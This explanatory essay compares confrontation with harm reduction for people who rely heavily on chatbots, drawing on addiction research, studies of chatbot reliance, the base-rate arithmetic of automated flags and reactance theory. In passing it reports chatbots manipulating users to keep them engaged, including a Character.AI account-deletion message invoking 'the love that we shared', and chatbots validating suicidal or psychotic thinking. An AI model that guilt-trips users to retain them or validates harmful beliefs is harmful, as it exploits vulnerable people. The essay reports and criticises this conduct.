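# Confrontation versus harm reduction when people rely heavily on chatbots

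## Heavy chatbot use and the two ways of responding to it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them for work, homework and errands, and some talk to them as they would to a friend. A companion chatbot is one that serves as a friend, partner or confidant. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) cites polling that found about 16% of American adults used one in 2025. Heavy use means frequent or long use of any chatbot, whether or not it causes harm. Over-reliance means that the person cannot easily do without the chatbot and that the use damages their functioning, relationships or judgement. Relatives, clinicians or companies who worry about a user can confront the person and impose limits, or they can keep talking with the person and try to reduce the damage first. Both responses come from the treatment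 of alcohol and drug problems, where practitioners have argued over them for decades.

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot from ten at night until two in the morning, most nights. His partner thinks he is working until one evening she picks up the family tablet and finds months of conversation, some of it about her. He still has his job, but he is too tired in the mornings to take the children to school, so she has been taking them.

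The man is invented, but his situation is ordinary enough to have reached the advice pages. *The New Relationship Minefield* (Haupt, 2026) describes people who discover painful secrets in their partners' chat histories. In The Irish Times' *It’s like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a reader reports feeling "very judged by AI", while the reader's husband says he now feels fully heard.

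A confronting partner would put the tablet on the table, tell the man that he is addicted and has been lying, and ask him to admit it and delete the account that night. A harm-reducing partner would ask what he gets from the conversations and tell him how they have hurt her. She can be as frank about the harm as the confronting partner, but she would not ask him to call himself an addict or quit. The two of them might agree that he logs off at midnight on weekdays and starts doing the school run again. If he stays on until one o'clock one Wednesday, the agreement still stands.

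### What confrontation is meant to do

Confrontation means telling a person directly that they have a problem and pressing them to admit it or stop, in a manner that ranges from caring to hostile. White and Miller (2007) noted in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* that motives also vary, with some people confronting out of concern and others out of contempt.

Two arguments support confrontation. The older one is that alcoholics are in denial. Harry Tiebout, a psychiatrist who wrote in the 1940s and 1950s, held that they could not see themselves accurately, because their defences justified the drinking and protected their self-esteem. He thought they changed only when they "hit bottom" and surrendered. If Tiebout was right, a gentle conversation achieves little, since the drinker sincerely believes there is nothing to discuss. The other argument is that relatives "enable" the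 drinking when they make excuses for a drinker or rescue him from trouble, because they protect him from the consequences. In 1973 the clergyman Vernon Johnson built both ideas into the Johnson intervention, a planned meeting at which relatives jointly confront a person and ask them to enter treatment. The meeting was meant to make the drinker hit bottom sooner.

These arguments can be judged separately. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a guide from the US government's agency for substance abuse treatment, reports that research does not support the belief that people with substance use disorders have more or stronger defences than other clients. That removes the main reason to think that only force will get through to them. The enabling argument doesn't depend on any claim about the addict's personality. The partner in the example does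 deal with the consequences each morning, and while she does, the man has less reason to go to bed. Norwegian support workers quoted in *Dilemmas in recovery-oriented practice* similarly worried that if staff keep tidying up after each crisis, carrying on with drugs becomes rather comfortable for clients. Those workers also thought that a non-moralising attitude made clients more honest with them. A relative can likewise stop shielding someone without accusing him of anything.

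### What harm reduction is meant to do

Harm reduction means lowering the damage a behaviour does without requiring the person to stop first. Single (1996), in *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy*, called harm reduction neutral about the long-term goal, which may or may not be abstinence.

The case for harm reduction starts with keeping people in contact with help. If help depends on stopping, people who cannot or will not stop go without it, and they may need it most. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* therefore rejects stopping as a precondition of support and values any positive change, however small. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* (Hawk, Coulter and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 23 patients and 17 staff at an American HIV clinic that works this way. One staff member recalled a woman who injected drugs every day. Her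 clinician did not expect to stop her, and told her that if she could inject daily, she could take her HIV medicine just before. The injection reminded her to take the pill, and tests could no longer detect the virus in her blood. One story from a successful clinic cannot prove that the approach works in general, but it illustrates the reasoning.

Hawk and colleagues drew six principles from the interviews, and two of them apply directly to a household. "Incrementalism" means counting any improvement as progress and planning for setbacks. "Accountability without termination" means that patients are responsible for the consequences of their choices, but the clinic does not dismiss them for missing a goal. The second principle partly answers the critics, who say that anything short of abstinence enables the behaviour.

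The fuller answer comes from evidence in drug policy. Clinics supplied narcotics to dependent patients in the early 1900s, but harm reduction took its modern form when public health specialists faced AIDS among people who inject drugs. They handed out clean needles, and bleach for washing used ones, without waiting for anyone to quit. Single interpreted the evaluations as showing that such programmes slowed the spread of disease without raising drug use in the general population. Needle programmes now operate in 93 countries, according to Harm Reduction International.

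This success carries over to chatbots only in part. A clean needle blocks a virus however often the person injects. The man with the tablet has no equivalent, because much of the harm comes from the hours he spends with the chatbot and the sleep and company he loses to it. Reducing harm in his case will usually mean reducing or reshaping the use.

Moderate drinking is therefore the closer precedent. Under the disease concept of alcoholism, some people could drink normally and others could never control their drinking. *The early history of ideas on brief interventions for alcohol* traces how researchers with a behavioural view of drinking challenged this division through the 1960s and 1970s. Resistance lasted longest where the problem was most severe. According to *Barriers to the dissemination of four harm reduction strategies*, a survey of treatment providers in Ontario, health professionals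 objected to harm reduction especially for clients they regarded as dependent.

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted an alcohol treatment as successful only if patients abstained or had no heavy drinking days, according to CASAA's *FDA endorses drinking reductions as valid clinical endpoint* (2025). Since February 2025, the FDA (2025) has also accepted a drop of two "risk drinking levels", which are bands of average daily consumption, as a main outcome in drug trials for adults with moderate to severe alcohol use disorder, the group for whom partial progress had been hardest to defend.

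In Single's Canadian survey figures, people's drinking pattern predicted problems better than their total consumption did. Among people who averaged less than one drink a week but had five or more at a sitting at least seven times a year, 17% reported drinking problems, compared with 7% of those who averaged more than seven drinks a week but never had five or more at a sitting. If chatbots resemble alcohol in this respect, which is a guess, the couple would do better to negotiate over use after midnight than over total weekly hours.

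### Four things that "pressure" can mean

Arguments about whether pressure works often go wrong because the word covers very different acts. White and Miller retell a 1983 newspaper report about an executive whose firm called a surprise meeting over his drinking. Colleagues criticised his work, and the firm threatened to fire him unless he sought help quickly. When he tried to deny the problem, the medical director told him to "shut up and listen", saying that alcoholics are liars. If he had entered treatment the next morning, nobody could have known whether the criticism, the threat or the insult had persuaded him.

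| Kind of pressure | What it consists of | What the partner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile verbal attack | Insult, ridicule or accusation aimed at the person's character | Call him a liar and an addict in front of his parents |
| Frank feedback | Specific information about the behaviour and its effects | Tell him that he has missed the school run nine times this month |
| Consequences attached to behaviour | A cost or reward that depends on what he does next | Stop covering for him in the mornings |
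| Removal of access | Someone else ends or restricts the use | Cancel the subscription or change the Wi-Fi password |

Attack and feedback can contain the same facts, but they differ in whether the speaker wants to hurt the listener or inform him. White and Miller mention heavy drinkers who cut down after receiving a letter that compared their drinking with the norm. The letter was frank but not hostile. They propose using "confrontation" to mean the goal of coming face to face with one's situation, and treating the best method of reaching that goal as a separate question. SAMHSA still uses the word for a method, but distinguishes adversarial confrontation from a constructive kind that takes place within a trusting relationship and offers hope of change.

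Loose labels have also muddled the research. In a 2007 Romanian study, patients who had recovered from delirium tremens, the confusion and shaking of severe alcohol withdrawal, watched videotapes of themselves in that state while a clinician explained the symptoms. Commentators called this confrontational, but the study had not used the word, and the procedure has little in common with the shouting matches also called confrontational.

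Consequences leave the choice with the person. Some follow naturally once a relative stops shielding the person from them, as when the man has to explain to the school why his children are late. Others are threatened, such as dismissal by the firm. Rewards also leave the choice with the person. SAMHSA describes contingency management, a counselling strategy that uses the prospect of a reward or a penalty to change behaviour.

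Removing access takes the choice away, at least for a time. A partner can seldom do this to an adult for long, since the adult can download another chatbot in a minute. A company can do it to all its users at once. The *Psychiatric Times* essay on companionship reports that young users filled forums with panic and grief when Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, capped use by under-18s at two hours a day and moved to end their open-ended chats. One complaint was about "losing the only 'person' who listens". Because no one had insulted these teenagers or told them they had a problem, their distress is some evidence about the effects of sudden loss but very little about those of confrontation.

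### Why "addiction" is a disputed word

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity instead of a substance. Gambling is the established example. In 2013 the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, placed gambling disorder in the same chapter as alcohol and drug disorders. Video gaming is only partly accepted as a behavioural addiction. The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, while the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD-11, includes gaming disorder as a diagnosis.

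In the theory behind the concept, an activity can reward a person by giving pleasure or by relieving something unpleasant such as loneliness, and each reward strengthens the habit. The psychologist Mark Griffiths listed six components that such addictions share: preoccupation, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, relapse, tolerance (a need for more and more) and use of the activity to change one's mood. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for symptoms in 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They found all of Griffiths' components except tolerance. Because the team searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked", the entries show that some people experience their use this way, but not how many do or whether a clinician would agree.

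*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that the word "addiction" requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which research on chatbots has not provided. It notes that researchers had already built at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on substance use disorders, and warns that the label could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. In *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Allen Frances, a psychiatrist who thinks the danger is enormous, compared AI companies to drug cartels, but he too judged it far too early to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals.

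If a partner insists that a man admit he is addicted to a chatbot, he can truthfully reply that no diagnostic manual contains that diagnosis. The couple then argue about the word instead of the mornings he has missed. Over-reliance is easier to discuss because it refers to damage that both of them can see.

Frances also noted that no guidance existed on treating compulsive chatbot use, and suggested taking hints from the treatment of other behavioural addictions. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* proposes that clinicians begin with gentle enquiry and move to more directed questions if necessary. No trials have yet tested this professional advice on chatbot users.

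### Where chatbots differ from drugs and gambling

Chatbots are useful, and the man may need one at work the next day, perhaps the same one. Karen Shen, quoted in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), described them as part of daily life for millions of people. Companion chatbots can also ease loneliness in people who are housebound and let socially anxious people practise conversation. A gambler who gives up betting loses little of practical value, but someone who gives up chatbots altogether loses more each year as schools and employers build them in, which weakens the case for abstinence as the default goal.

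Chatbot use doesn't cause intoxication or overdose either, and the user is sober whenever someone wants to talk to him about it. But the lack of visible signs also makes heavy use easy to hide, and a partner may learn of it only from the chat log. She can learn far more from the log than from an empty bottle, including what he has said about her. Chatbot use can also be dangerous even though no drug is involved. Frances warns that chatbots can validate psychotic or suicidal thinking in vulnerable users.

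The oddest difference from gambling or drinking is that a chatbot replies. After an argument, the man can ask it whether his partner is being unreasonable, and it may well say that she is. KQED's *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* describes chatbots as available at all hours and never asking anything of the user. A worried partner has to ask for something, and so compares badly. Some products also try to persuade users to stay. Shen and colleagues open their paper with the message that Character.AI showed to users who tried to delete their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". A chatbot could also use its replies to give better advice, such as suggesting that the user go to bed.

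Whoever writes those messages may have money at stake. Frances argues that chatbots are programmed above all for engagement, and he compares free access to a dealer's free samples. His essay is a polemic, and the incentive depends on the business model. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people use its chatbot. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same whether a subscriber chats for four minutes a night or four hours, and heavier use raises its computing bill, though it still wants the subscriber to renew. Distillers and bookmakers also profit from their heaviest customers, but unlike a chatbot, they aren't talking with the customer when he wonders whether to stop.

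## Telling over-reliance from heavy use

The man in the example uses the chatbot heavily, at four hours a night, but he is over-reliant only if this use also does damage and he has difficulty doing without it. His partner can already see some damage, because she does the school run, but she doesn't know how he would manage if the chatbot went down for a week. Researchers have studied other users by analysing their conversations, giving them questionnaires and collecting what they write about themselves. Each method shows some signs more clearly than others.

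### What conversations reveal

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit criteria in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had a language model rate the conversations, including on a scale for reliance. That rating depends on what happens when the AI is unavailable, so a user who copes normally scores "none", however much they chat.

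Long or frequent conversations therefore do not count as evidence of reliance, and neither does confiding painful things or asking about every area of life. The team rated affection on a separate scale for attachment, so someone can call the chatbot a friend and still score "none" for reliance.

| Level | How the user manages without the AI | Example from the rating instructions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
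| None | Normally | Asks for help with meal plans for a diabetes they have managed for 15 years |
| Mild | Uneasily, but keeps functioning | Sent one email without the AI's review and worried about it all day |
| Moderate | With difficulty and distress | Came back three times in a day about a conflict with the boss, after trying a journal and a partner |
| Severe | Hardly or not at all | Asks whether to get up, what to wear and whether to eat breakfast |

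The levels are still debatable. One example of "moderate" reliance is an anxious user who texts a partner or does breathing exercises when the AI is down. This is harder and takes longer than using the AI, but it works, and many relatives would call it coping. One "severe" example is a depressed user who panicked during an outage but kept up basic functioning, even though "severe" is defined as being unable to function.

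The model rated about one in 390 conversations (3,850) as showing moderate or severe reliance. In roughly a quarter of these, the user's other support had collapsed, meaning friends, family or professionals were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the other users had some human support, and the AI filled the gaps.

One in 390 is a rate per conversation, and the rate per person could be higher or lower. Somebody who opens ten conversations a day has ten chances to enter the sample. If a dependent user never mentions their dependence, the conversation is rated "none". The model's ratings also contain errors. When a person rated 50 conversations on all seven of the study's scales, the model chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error matters when it turns "mild" into "moderate". The figures describe users of one general-purpose assistant,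 and companion chatbots may attract different people.

### Why comfort has no threshold

Reliance on a companion chatbot is harder to judge because comfort is what the product offers. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts companion chatbots with AI that helps people make decisions. With decision-making AI, the threshold for over-reliance is fairly clear because the person has accepted a wrong answer. If a chatbot gives the man the wrong tax deadline and he misses the real one, anybody can identify the mistake. But when it consoles him at one in the morning, there is no wrong answer to identify, so someone would have to decide how much consolation from a machine is too much.

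Nguyen and colleagues looked for reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's own judgement, rather than for a set amount of use. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours that can appear in a conversation, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, or saying that nobody else is needed. They listed 35 harms separately so they could check whether the behaviours and harms occur together instead of assuming it.

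They then applied both lists to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app. They had already removed histories that consisted only of role-play. Three to five people coded each history, and a label was kept if most of them supported it. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one harm in 10.5%.

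The two most common behaviours were treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and telling it about one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues consider neither harmful in itself, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 63% of companion users are over-reliant. One user got the companion label for asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Behaviours closer to the ordinary meaning of over-reliance were rare. In five histories, users claimed that only the AI could meet their needs, and the coders found compulsive returning in one. A few relationships looked very different from the rest, with five histories containing 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

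The harm figure also needs care because "dependency" is on the list of harms and "emotional dependence" is on the list of behaviours, so some of the overlap comes from the definitions. Other harms were closer to bad service. Over-reliance hardly explains the distress of one man who told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and got a question about his name in reply.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. The models did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14, but failed on compulsive returning and having no need to talk to others, which are among the signs that would worry a relative most. The failures may come from a lack of data, since the models had only six examples across both behaviours. But compulsive returning would also be easier to detect from a record of when the person logged on than from a transcript.

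### Whether heavy use does harm

Questionnaires can track the same people beyond a single conversation. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial that measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use". *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and use to change one's mood under problematic use.

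In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These links held after the researchers adjusted for each person's score at the start. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for problematic use, and all four are very unlikely to be due to chance.

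Loneliness could still explain the heavy use, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, that person might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove the effect of the breakup. A newer version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the conditions the researchers assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse regardless of their condition.

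The trial also had few heavy users, so applying its results to someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night is guesswork. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After the first week, the mean score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

A longer study followed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia through their ordinary lives, with four surveys over 12 months. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn published it in *Psychological Science* as *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, which included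 asking for advice on life decisions.

Folk and Dunn surveyed the same people repeatedly, so they could check which change came first. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and people whose use increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. The second result is the best evidence that chatbots themselves add to loneliness, but it rests on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, disconnected people again turned to chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict less connection afterwards. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

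Experiments that compare chatbot users with non-users should better show which way the effect runs. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships over 21 days, though people who thought of the chatbot as more human reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which the Replika group was less lonely than the comparison group after one, three and five months. Neither result rules out harm to a minority, since an average can stay flat while a few people get much worse.

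The time people spend with a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they rely on it too much. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion chatbots, session length had no significant direct link with loneliness. Groups that the researchers labelled "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users" scored equally high on problematic use. Heavier users also had smaller social networks, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had displaced friends or whether these users already had few.

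There is stronger evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely, though both may be true of the same person. If the man began his late conversations because he already felt alone in the marriage, cutting his hours would let him sleep more but wouldn't ease his loneliness. His partner would need to ask whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first before deciding what to limit.

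### Users' own accounts and the addiction label

Some users are sure that the chatbot is harming them. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) collected 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by writers who appeared to be 13 to 17. One had spent every break and lunch on the app and skipped classes for it. Another had stopped drawing and writing fan fiction. A third reported 89 hours of screen time in a week.

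The researchers sorted the posts by Griffiths' six components of addiction. Conflict was the most prominent, with 18.9% of posts expressing frustration at the writer's own use and 12.6% describing putting the app ahead of everything else. Attachment to the bots, which the researchers counted as preoccupation, appeared in 13.5%. Relapse after an attempt to quit appeared in 4.7%, and use to improve one's mood in 4.1%. The team found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", and teenagers who use chatbots heavily without problems have little reason to write such posts. The percentages therefore don't measure how common over-reliance is among teenagers.

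Shen and colleagues found no tolerance in their Reddit entries, while Namvarpour and colleagues found all six components, including tolerance. The difference comes from very few posts. Thirteen described use that began innocently and became serious, and five described needing more over time. Only those five fit the usual meaning of tolerance, since many hobbies also begin casually and become serious.

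Critics such as Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues object to this kind of stretching in scales modelled on substance use disorders. Someone who thinks often about heroin, takes it to feel better and is upset when it runs out probably has a problem, but someone who gives the same answers about a chatbot may be using it to write a novel. In the Reddit study, 6.9% of posts counted towards withdrawal because the writer was upset by changes to the site. Some of those writers were grieving for a deleted character, but customers also complain when a company spoils a product they like.

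Research on video games gives the critics some support. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that deeply involved players were doing better than lonely players who played casually. A scale that mostly measures involvement would have flagged the deeply involved players instead of the lonely ones.

Defenders of the concept of chatbot addiction reply that it was never meant to cover frequent use alone. Namvarpour and colleagues accept that high engagement is harmless unless it causes distress or impairment, and the pupil who skips classes is plainly impaired. Refusing to recognise such cases to avoid the word "addiction" would leave that pupil without help. A person can also deserve help without a diagnosis.

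The reply succeeds if impairment is a requirement rather than one more item on a list. A person whose life is going well can still score high on a scale that adds up points for preoccupation, mood and withdrawal. Distress is a less reliable test than impairment, because some teenagers seemed unhappy mainly about how others would judge them. One asked whether spending so much time on the app was really bad if it brought joy. Once a problem has been established, the components can still help describe it, for instance whether the person chats mainly to escape a low mood.

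Nguyen and colleagues mention a questionnaire, the LLM-D12, that distinguishes dependence on a chatbot for tasks from dependence on it as a relationship. An employee who can no longer write a report without the chatbot needs different help from a widower who can't get through an evening without it.

### How much a warning flag is worth

A company with a large user base can't interview everyone, so it may use an automatic detector. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 users, or 1%, are over-reliant. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would be a good one.

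The detector correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 over-reliant users and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000 users, which is 4,950 people. Altogether it flags 5,850 people, of whom only about 15% are over-reliant. Users who are not over-reliant are so numerous that even a 5% error rate among them produces more than five wrong flags for every correct one.

The result depends heavily on how common over-reliance is among the people screened:

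| Share of 100,000 users who are over-reliant | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

The last row explains why Nguyen and colleagues are cautious about their own detectors. They tested each of the 14 detectors on a set of messages in which one in five showed the behaviour it was meant to detect. This made the detectors comparable, but most of the behaviours are far rarer in real conversations, so a larger share of the flags there would be wrong.

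If the company in the example locked every flagged account, it would cut off 4,950 people who were not over-reliant to reach 900 who were. Telling all 5,850 that they were addicted would be false for about 85% of them. A brief question about whether the user has been sleeping would take a wrongly flagged person a few seconds to answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude more generally that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that a detector alone should never justify a drastic one. They also warn that missing someone who is over-reliant does harm, which is a reason to ask the question rather than ignore the flag.

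The answers can then serve as a second test. Suppose they correctly identify 90% of the over-reliant people among those flagged and wrongly identify 5% of the others. That leaves 810 over-reliant people and about 250 others, so roughly 77% of the remaining group is over-reliant. The company could reasonably offer these people more, such as help setting a nightly limit. The improvement depends on the second test using new information. A second model that reads the same transcript will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, whereas a user can reveal something that isn't in it, such as having missed work.

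A user's partner starts with better evidence than the chatbot company, which has to pick him out of 100,000 people by his messages alone. She knows, for example, that he has missed the school run nine times this month, so she is entitled to be frank with him about that straight away. She still has to find out whether he can do without the chatbot, and she could begin by asking how he slept on their last holiday, when he had no signal.

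## How pressure leads to resistance and concealment

Suppose the partner skips the question about the holiday and confronts the man, blaming the nine missed school runs on addiction and telling him to delete the account tonight. That threatens his freedom to decide how he spends his evenings and his standing as a father and an honest man. He gets angry and argues that it was seven mornings, that she watches television until eleven herself, and that no doctor recognises chatbot addiction. Afterwards he can openly defy her, cut down, or carry on where she won't see it, and for a while she won't be able to tell whether he has cut down or is hiding his use.

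The early steps of this sequence, from threat to anger to counter-argument, have much better evidence behind them than the last one.

### The urge to win back a freedom

The man's reaction is what the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966 as reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that one feels is being taken away. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, set out Brehm's theory in four parts. A person believes he is free to do something, meaning he knows of the option and feels able to take it. Somebody then threatens or removes that freedom. This arouses reactance, which drives him to get the freedom back.

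Reynolds-Tylus (2019) notes in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that people feel reactance only if they believed they had the threatened freedom in the first place. Someone who has agreed to log off at midnight has already given up the freedom to stay on later, so a reminder should provoke him less than a new order would. Brehm also expected stronger reactance when nothing else meets the same need. That would matter a good deal for someone whose only confidant is a chatbot, but researchers have hardly tested it.

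The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. In a 1991 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, college students drank more after strongly worded warnings about alcohol than after mild ones. People may also restore the freedom indirectly by coming to like the forbidden activity more, thinking less of whoever issued the threat, or denying that there is a problem. Tiebout considered denial a symptom of alcoholism, but reactance theory predicts it in anyone who feels ordered around.

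For decades the theory was hard to test, because Brehm believed that nobody could measure reactance directly. Researchers inferred it from the outcome, and too often attributed a message's failure to it. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a measure. They asked people to rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message had made them, and to write down what they thought while reading it. Coders then counted the negative thoughts. Anger and negative thoughts overlapped so much that Dillard and Shen treated them as one state.

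*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies and reports a correlation of 0.20 between forceful language and reactance. If half the readers got the forceful version, roughly 58% of that half would show above-average reactance, compared with 42% of the other half. Forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger, and anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If anger were the only way forceful wording reduced persuasion, the overall effect would be the product of these two correlations, about −0.05, which is tiny.

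A second analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Its results also broadly fitted the theory but varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and failed persuasion was consistent but fairly weak. Words such as "must" made people feel threatened, but a message with more of them did not reliably provoke a stronger reaction.

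So one bossy sentence probably does little harm. But these experiments mostly tested written messages from strangers. A partner could have a stronger effect because she can repeat herself, and because people find a source more threatening when it has power over them. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a proposed "reactive spiral", in which a person still angry about one threat becomes oversensitive to the next. If the man is still angry about Monday's argument, he may hear a neutral question on Tuesday as another attack.

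Some changes of wording can reduce reactance. Messages about skin cancer provoked less of it when they offered a choice of sunscreen or protective clothing than when they recommended only one. Reminding people that the decision is theirs also often helps, although it can backfire when the message is already mild.

One finding favours confrontation. In a 2021 study, when participants felt uncertain, a controlling message provoked no more reactance than a supportive one. Someone badly shaken by being found out might therefore tolerate blunt demands that he would otherwise reject. But the finding concerns only reactance, and a person can tolerate a demand without acting on it.

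### What happened when therapists changed their style

Therapy is a better test of conversation than leaflets are, because a therapist can respond to the client. Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, coded videotaped sessions to see how clients responded to what the therapist had just done. Clients were more likely to resist after the therapist confronted or taught them, and less likely to resist after the therapist supported them or encouraged them to talk.

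This first study could not show whether confrontation caused resistance or the reverse, since a therapist may confront a client because the client is already being difficult. In a second study, Patterson and Forgatch therefore had therapists change their behaviour on purpose, using what psychologists call an ABAB reversal. The therapist works in one style (A), switches to teaching and confronting (B), then repeats both. If resistance rose only once, the client might have grown tired or reached a painful topic. A rise each time the therapist switched to teaching and confronting is much harder to explain that way. Patterson and Forgatch concluded that the therapists' behaviour had produced the increase. White and Miller conclude that counsellors can raise and lower resistance in the same client within one session.

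The result for teaching suggests that even calm facts can provoke resistance. A partner who politely and correctly explains the effects of short sleep is teaching. Patterson and Forgatch called the result a paradox for therapists whose job is to change behaviour, since they can't do that without teaching.

*A functional analysis of resistance during parent training therapy* reviews studies from the same research programme, in which therapists taught parents how to handle their children. Across the treatment of 70 children, parents resisted more as therapists stepped up their efforts towards the middle of treatment. When resistance later fell, parents' discipline tended to improve. Some resistance may therefore be a normal response to being asked to change, and one bad-tempered reply does not necessarily mean that a partner should have kept quiet.

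These clients were parents whom nobody had accused of an addiction, and they could stop seeing the professional, whereas the man has to go on living with his critic. The experiment also measured only what people did during the session, so outcomes such as later drinking need separate trials.

### How confrontation and denial sustain each other

Addicts are no more defensive than other clients, yet for decades counsellors believed that they were. White and Miller suggest that the counsellors had seen a lot of denial but had helped to produce it. People become defensive when someone accuses, labels or threatens them. A counsellor who expects denial confronts the client, the client becomes defensive, and the counsellor takes this as proof that the client is in denial and needs more confrontation.

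In the parent-training research, the parents' resistance also changed how the therapists behaved, so each side was reacting to the other.

At home, the cycle might start when the partner tells the man that he is addicted. He says that he isn't, and she replies that addicts always say that. She would now take either an admission or a denial as confirmation. He raises his voice, so she brings in his parents, and he has more standing to lose in front of them.

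The accusation may still be true when this cycle occurs. Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot may deny it sincerely, or may lie. But someone who doesn't would also object to the label, so an objection gives the partner very little evidence either way. In one clinical sample that White and Miller cite, patients who showed more denial stayed in treatment longer and did better. Missed mornings are better evidence because they don't depend on how he reacts to the conversation.

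Reactance is only one reason people argue back. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists two others, reluctance to change and concern about being deceived. The man may fear losing the one place where he feels heard, and telling him that the choice is his would not address that fear. He may have noticed that she read only the conversations about herself, and so distrust her summary of the rest. He may also be right that it was seven mornings.

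### When silence looks safer than telling

A person pressured to rely less on a chatbot can openly refuse, which prolongs the argument, or actually cut back, which means giving up something he values. He can avoid both by hiding his use, as long as no one finds out. A simple rule, invented for illustration, shows when a person would tell others about his use instead.

Let *p* be the chance that the other person reacts supportively, *S* the value of that support and *C* the cost of a bad reaction. Count staying silent as zero. Telling then brings an expected gain of *pS* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so the person tells when

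*pS* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*S* + *C*).

With *S* = 2 and *C* = 6, *p* must exceed 6/8, or 0.75. If a bad reaction would do less harm, so that *C* falls to 2, *p* need only exceed 0.5. A man who thinks he has a 60% chance of a sympathetic hearing would keep quiet in the first case and own up in the second.

An ultimatum can discourage honesty. If the partner says she will leave the next time she catches him, she raises *C*, and if she says it in a fury, he will probably lower his estimate of *p* as well. She could offset this by making honesty worth more. With *C* still at 6, raising *S* from 2 to 6 also lowers the threshold to 0.5.

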